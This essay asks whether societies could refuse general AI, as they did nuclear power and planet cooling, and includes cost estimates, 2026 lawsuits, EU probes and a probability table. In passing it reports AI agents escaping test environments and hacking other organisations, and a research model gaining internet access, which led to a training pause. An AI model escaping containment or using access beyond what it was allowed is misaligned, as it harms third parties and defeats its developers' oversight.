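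General AI would be far more tempting to develop. On Sytsma's assumptions, having AI agents one year sooner could be worth about $340 billion even to a developer that kept only 2 per cent of the gain. That is 34 times what a large country could gain in a year from cooling the planet. The cases of refusal show that societies can forgo a technology that is very valuable to the world, but they don't show that societies can forgo one this valuable to its developers.

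### Can people at least choose the route?

Drago claims that people can change which technologies come first, and his best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades while both were too expensive to compete, and both are now among the cheapest sources of electricity. People who dislike a technology can therefore make it easier to refuse by developing a substitute. A good enough collection of narrow AI systems might be such a substitute for general AI.

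Drago also argues that the AI boom resulted from choices. Google did not have to publish its research on the transformer, donors did not have to fund OpenAI, and OpenAI did not have to release ChatGPT, which most of its staff did not expect to succeed. He thinks these decisions brought general AI decades closer. A determinist could accept all of this, because a few decades make little difference to whether general AI arrives within a century.

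They can still make a great difference to the people alive at the time. *Water Above the Ocean* compares the former British colonies, nearly all of which would eventually have become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, but India's independence displaced millions of people and led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. Even someone sure that general AI will come might therefore want to delay it until governments are better prepared.

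### Would AI be harder to refuse?

A ban on AI would become harder to enforce with time. The amount of computing a dollar buys has been growing by 49% a year. If that continued for 20 years, a training run that now costs $1 billion would cost about $340,000, and better algorithms would reduce the cost further. This is an example of Bostrom's point about neglected technologies. Reactors and aircraft have not become cheaper nearly as fast as computing has. A ban would probably slow the improvement in chips, since chip makers would lose some of their best customers, but would not stop it unless governments restricted ordinary computers too.

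AI also has a large body of published research and many people who have built careers on it, whereas the taboo on cooling the planet worked while the field was tiny. AI Impacts adds that inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is updating a search engine. And if one system could endanger the whole world, a ban that stopped nine projects out of ten would not be enough.

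For now, though, the largest models need enormous data centres and chips that come almost entirely from one Taiwanese company. Governments that agreed on a ban could start by controlling those chips. The supply of nuclear fuel is similarly concentrated and visible, which has helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

Determinists also tend to assume that countries will remain as bad at cooperating as they are now. A century is long enough for this to change, and AI itself might help governments negotiate agreements and check that others are keeping them. A commenter on the forum post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that cheap surveillance will let states enforce much stricter policies than they could in the past. That would make a permanent ban more practical, but many people might consider the surveillance worse than the AI.

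### Who is trying to stop AI now?

Opponents of AI are already using some of the methods that worked against nuclear power. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices. They cite warnings by the companies' leaders about the end of civilisation and say that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

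The complaint thus attacks determinism as well as AI. Dotson (2015) writes that scholars of technology widely recognise an antidemocratic slant in determinism. People who believe a technology is inevitable have little reason to ask whether they want it, and companies that call it inevitable can avoid the question.

In September Florida also asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want a court order barring the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Both requests would allow development under conditions. American nuclear regulation also began with conditions, and they eventually became too expensive to meet.

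The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and three other firms among the victims.

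The Commission could fine each company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, or 11 days of sales. That might encourage more careful testing, but would hardly persuade anyone to give up general AI. European law also exempts some research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the exemption reaches in this case. If it covers the companies' internal work, the law can restrict what they sell in Europe but not what they invent.

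Local opposition could slow AI more directly. The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won’t Save the AI Buildout* describes communities that object to data centres over noise, water use and strain on the grid, and surveys in which people blame data centres for higher bills. Many of these groups also oppose the small nuclear reactors that might power the data centres, according to the newsletter post *The axis of US decline*. The American movement against nuclear power also began at one site, Bodega Bay in California, where protesters stopped a plant in 1964. But a company that can't build a data centre in one county can usually build it in another, or abroad.

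Demand for one technology could also end the refusal of another. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the present revival of nuclear power almost exclusively serves AI's demand for electricity. If that demand leads American companies to build many new reactors, it will have ended a refusal that lasted more than 40 years, which would be some evidence for the determinists' view.

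AI companies have occasionally paused their own work. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It resumed with stricter containment. The pauses show that a leading company can halt its most valuable research for safety reasons, even with competitors close behind. But they lasted less than a month in total, and OpenAI intended to resume each time.

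None of this amounts to a refusal yet. AI Impacts found that memorable accidents did much to turn people against nuclear power, sometimes decades later, and the hacking incidents of 2026 may eventually do the same for AI. They are already the best evidence the plaintiffs and the Commission have. But while Chernobyl and Fukushima turned voters in Italy and Germany against nuclear power, they changed much less in France, and one willing country might be enough to bring about general AI.

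### How much do stronger incentives change the answer?

Bostrom remarks that the distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. We may not know where a traveller will be after one hour, but be confident that she will have reached her destination after five. A simple example applies this to general AI and shows where incentives matter most.

Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is 2 per cent, and stronger incentives would double it to 4 per cent. The last column of the table adds a worldwide ban. Nobody can build AGI while the ban holds, but each year it has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down. After a breakdown, the yearly chance of AGI is 4 per cent.

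| Horizon | 2% a year | 4% a year | Ban that may break down, then 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 30 years | 45% | 71% | 20% |
| 100 years | 87% | 98% | 75% |

For the last column, the chance that the ban still holds after *n* years is 0.98^*n*, and the chance that it has broken down but AGI has not arrived is 0.98^*n* − 0.96^*n*. The chance that AGI has arrived is therefore 1 − (2 × 0.98^*n* − 0.96^*n*).

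Doubling the yearly chance adds about 9 percentage points to the total chance over 5 years, 25 over 30 years and 12 over a century. The difference is largest after 34 years. The strength of the incentive matters most over decades, because even strong incentives have little time to work in a few years, and weak ones are nearly enough over a century.

The ban also has less effect over a century, lowering the chance of AGI by about 50 percentage points over 30 years but by only about 23 over 100 years, compared with the 4 per cent column. To keep the chance below half for a century, the yearly chance would have to stay below 0.7 per cent throughout. A ban also becomes more likely to fail as more people become able to break it. If two governments could build AGI and each had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the ban in any year, the ban would have about a 2 per cent chance of failing each year.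 With ten such governments, the figure would be almost 10 per cent.

Like the earlier example of 3 per cent a year, these numbers depend on AGI being feasible and the yearly chance staying the same. That chance is probably well above 2 per cent for the next few years, because AI is already close to the threshold and spending is growing fast. It could fall later if spending slows or governments intervene.

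Uncertainty about the yearly chance of AGI also matters, especially over a century. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 4 per cent, because incentives prevail, or 0.2 per cent, because societies firmly refuse the technology. The average is 2.1 per cent, and the chance of AGI within 5 years is 10 per cent, as in the first column. But the chance within a century is 58 per cent instead of 87, because AGI probably won't arrive in that time if societies refuse it. Someone who is very confident that general AI will come by 2125 must therefore be confident that no such refusal will last. None of the refusals AI Impacts investigated is yet much more than 60 years old.
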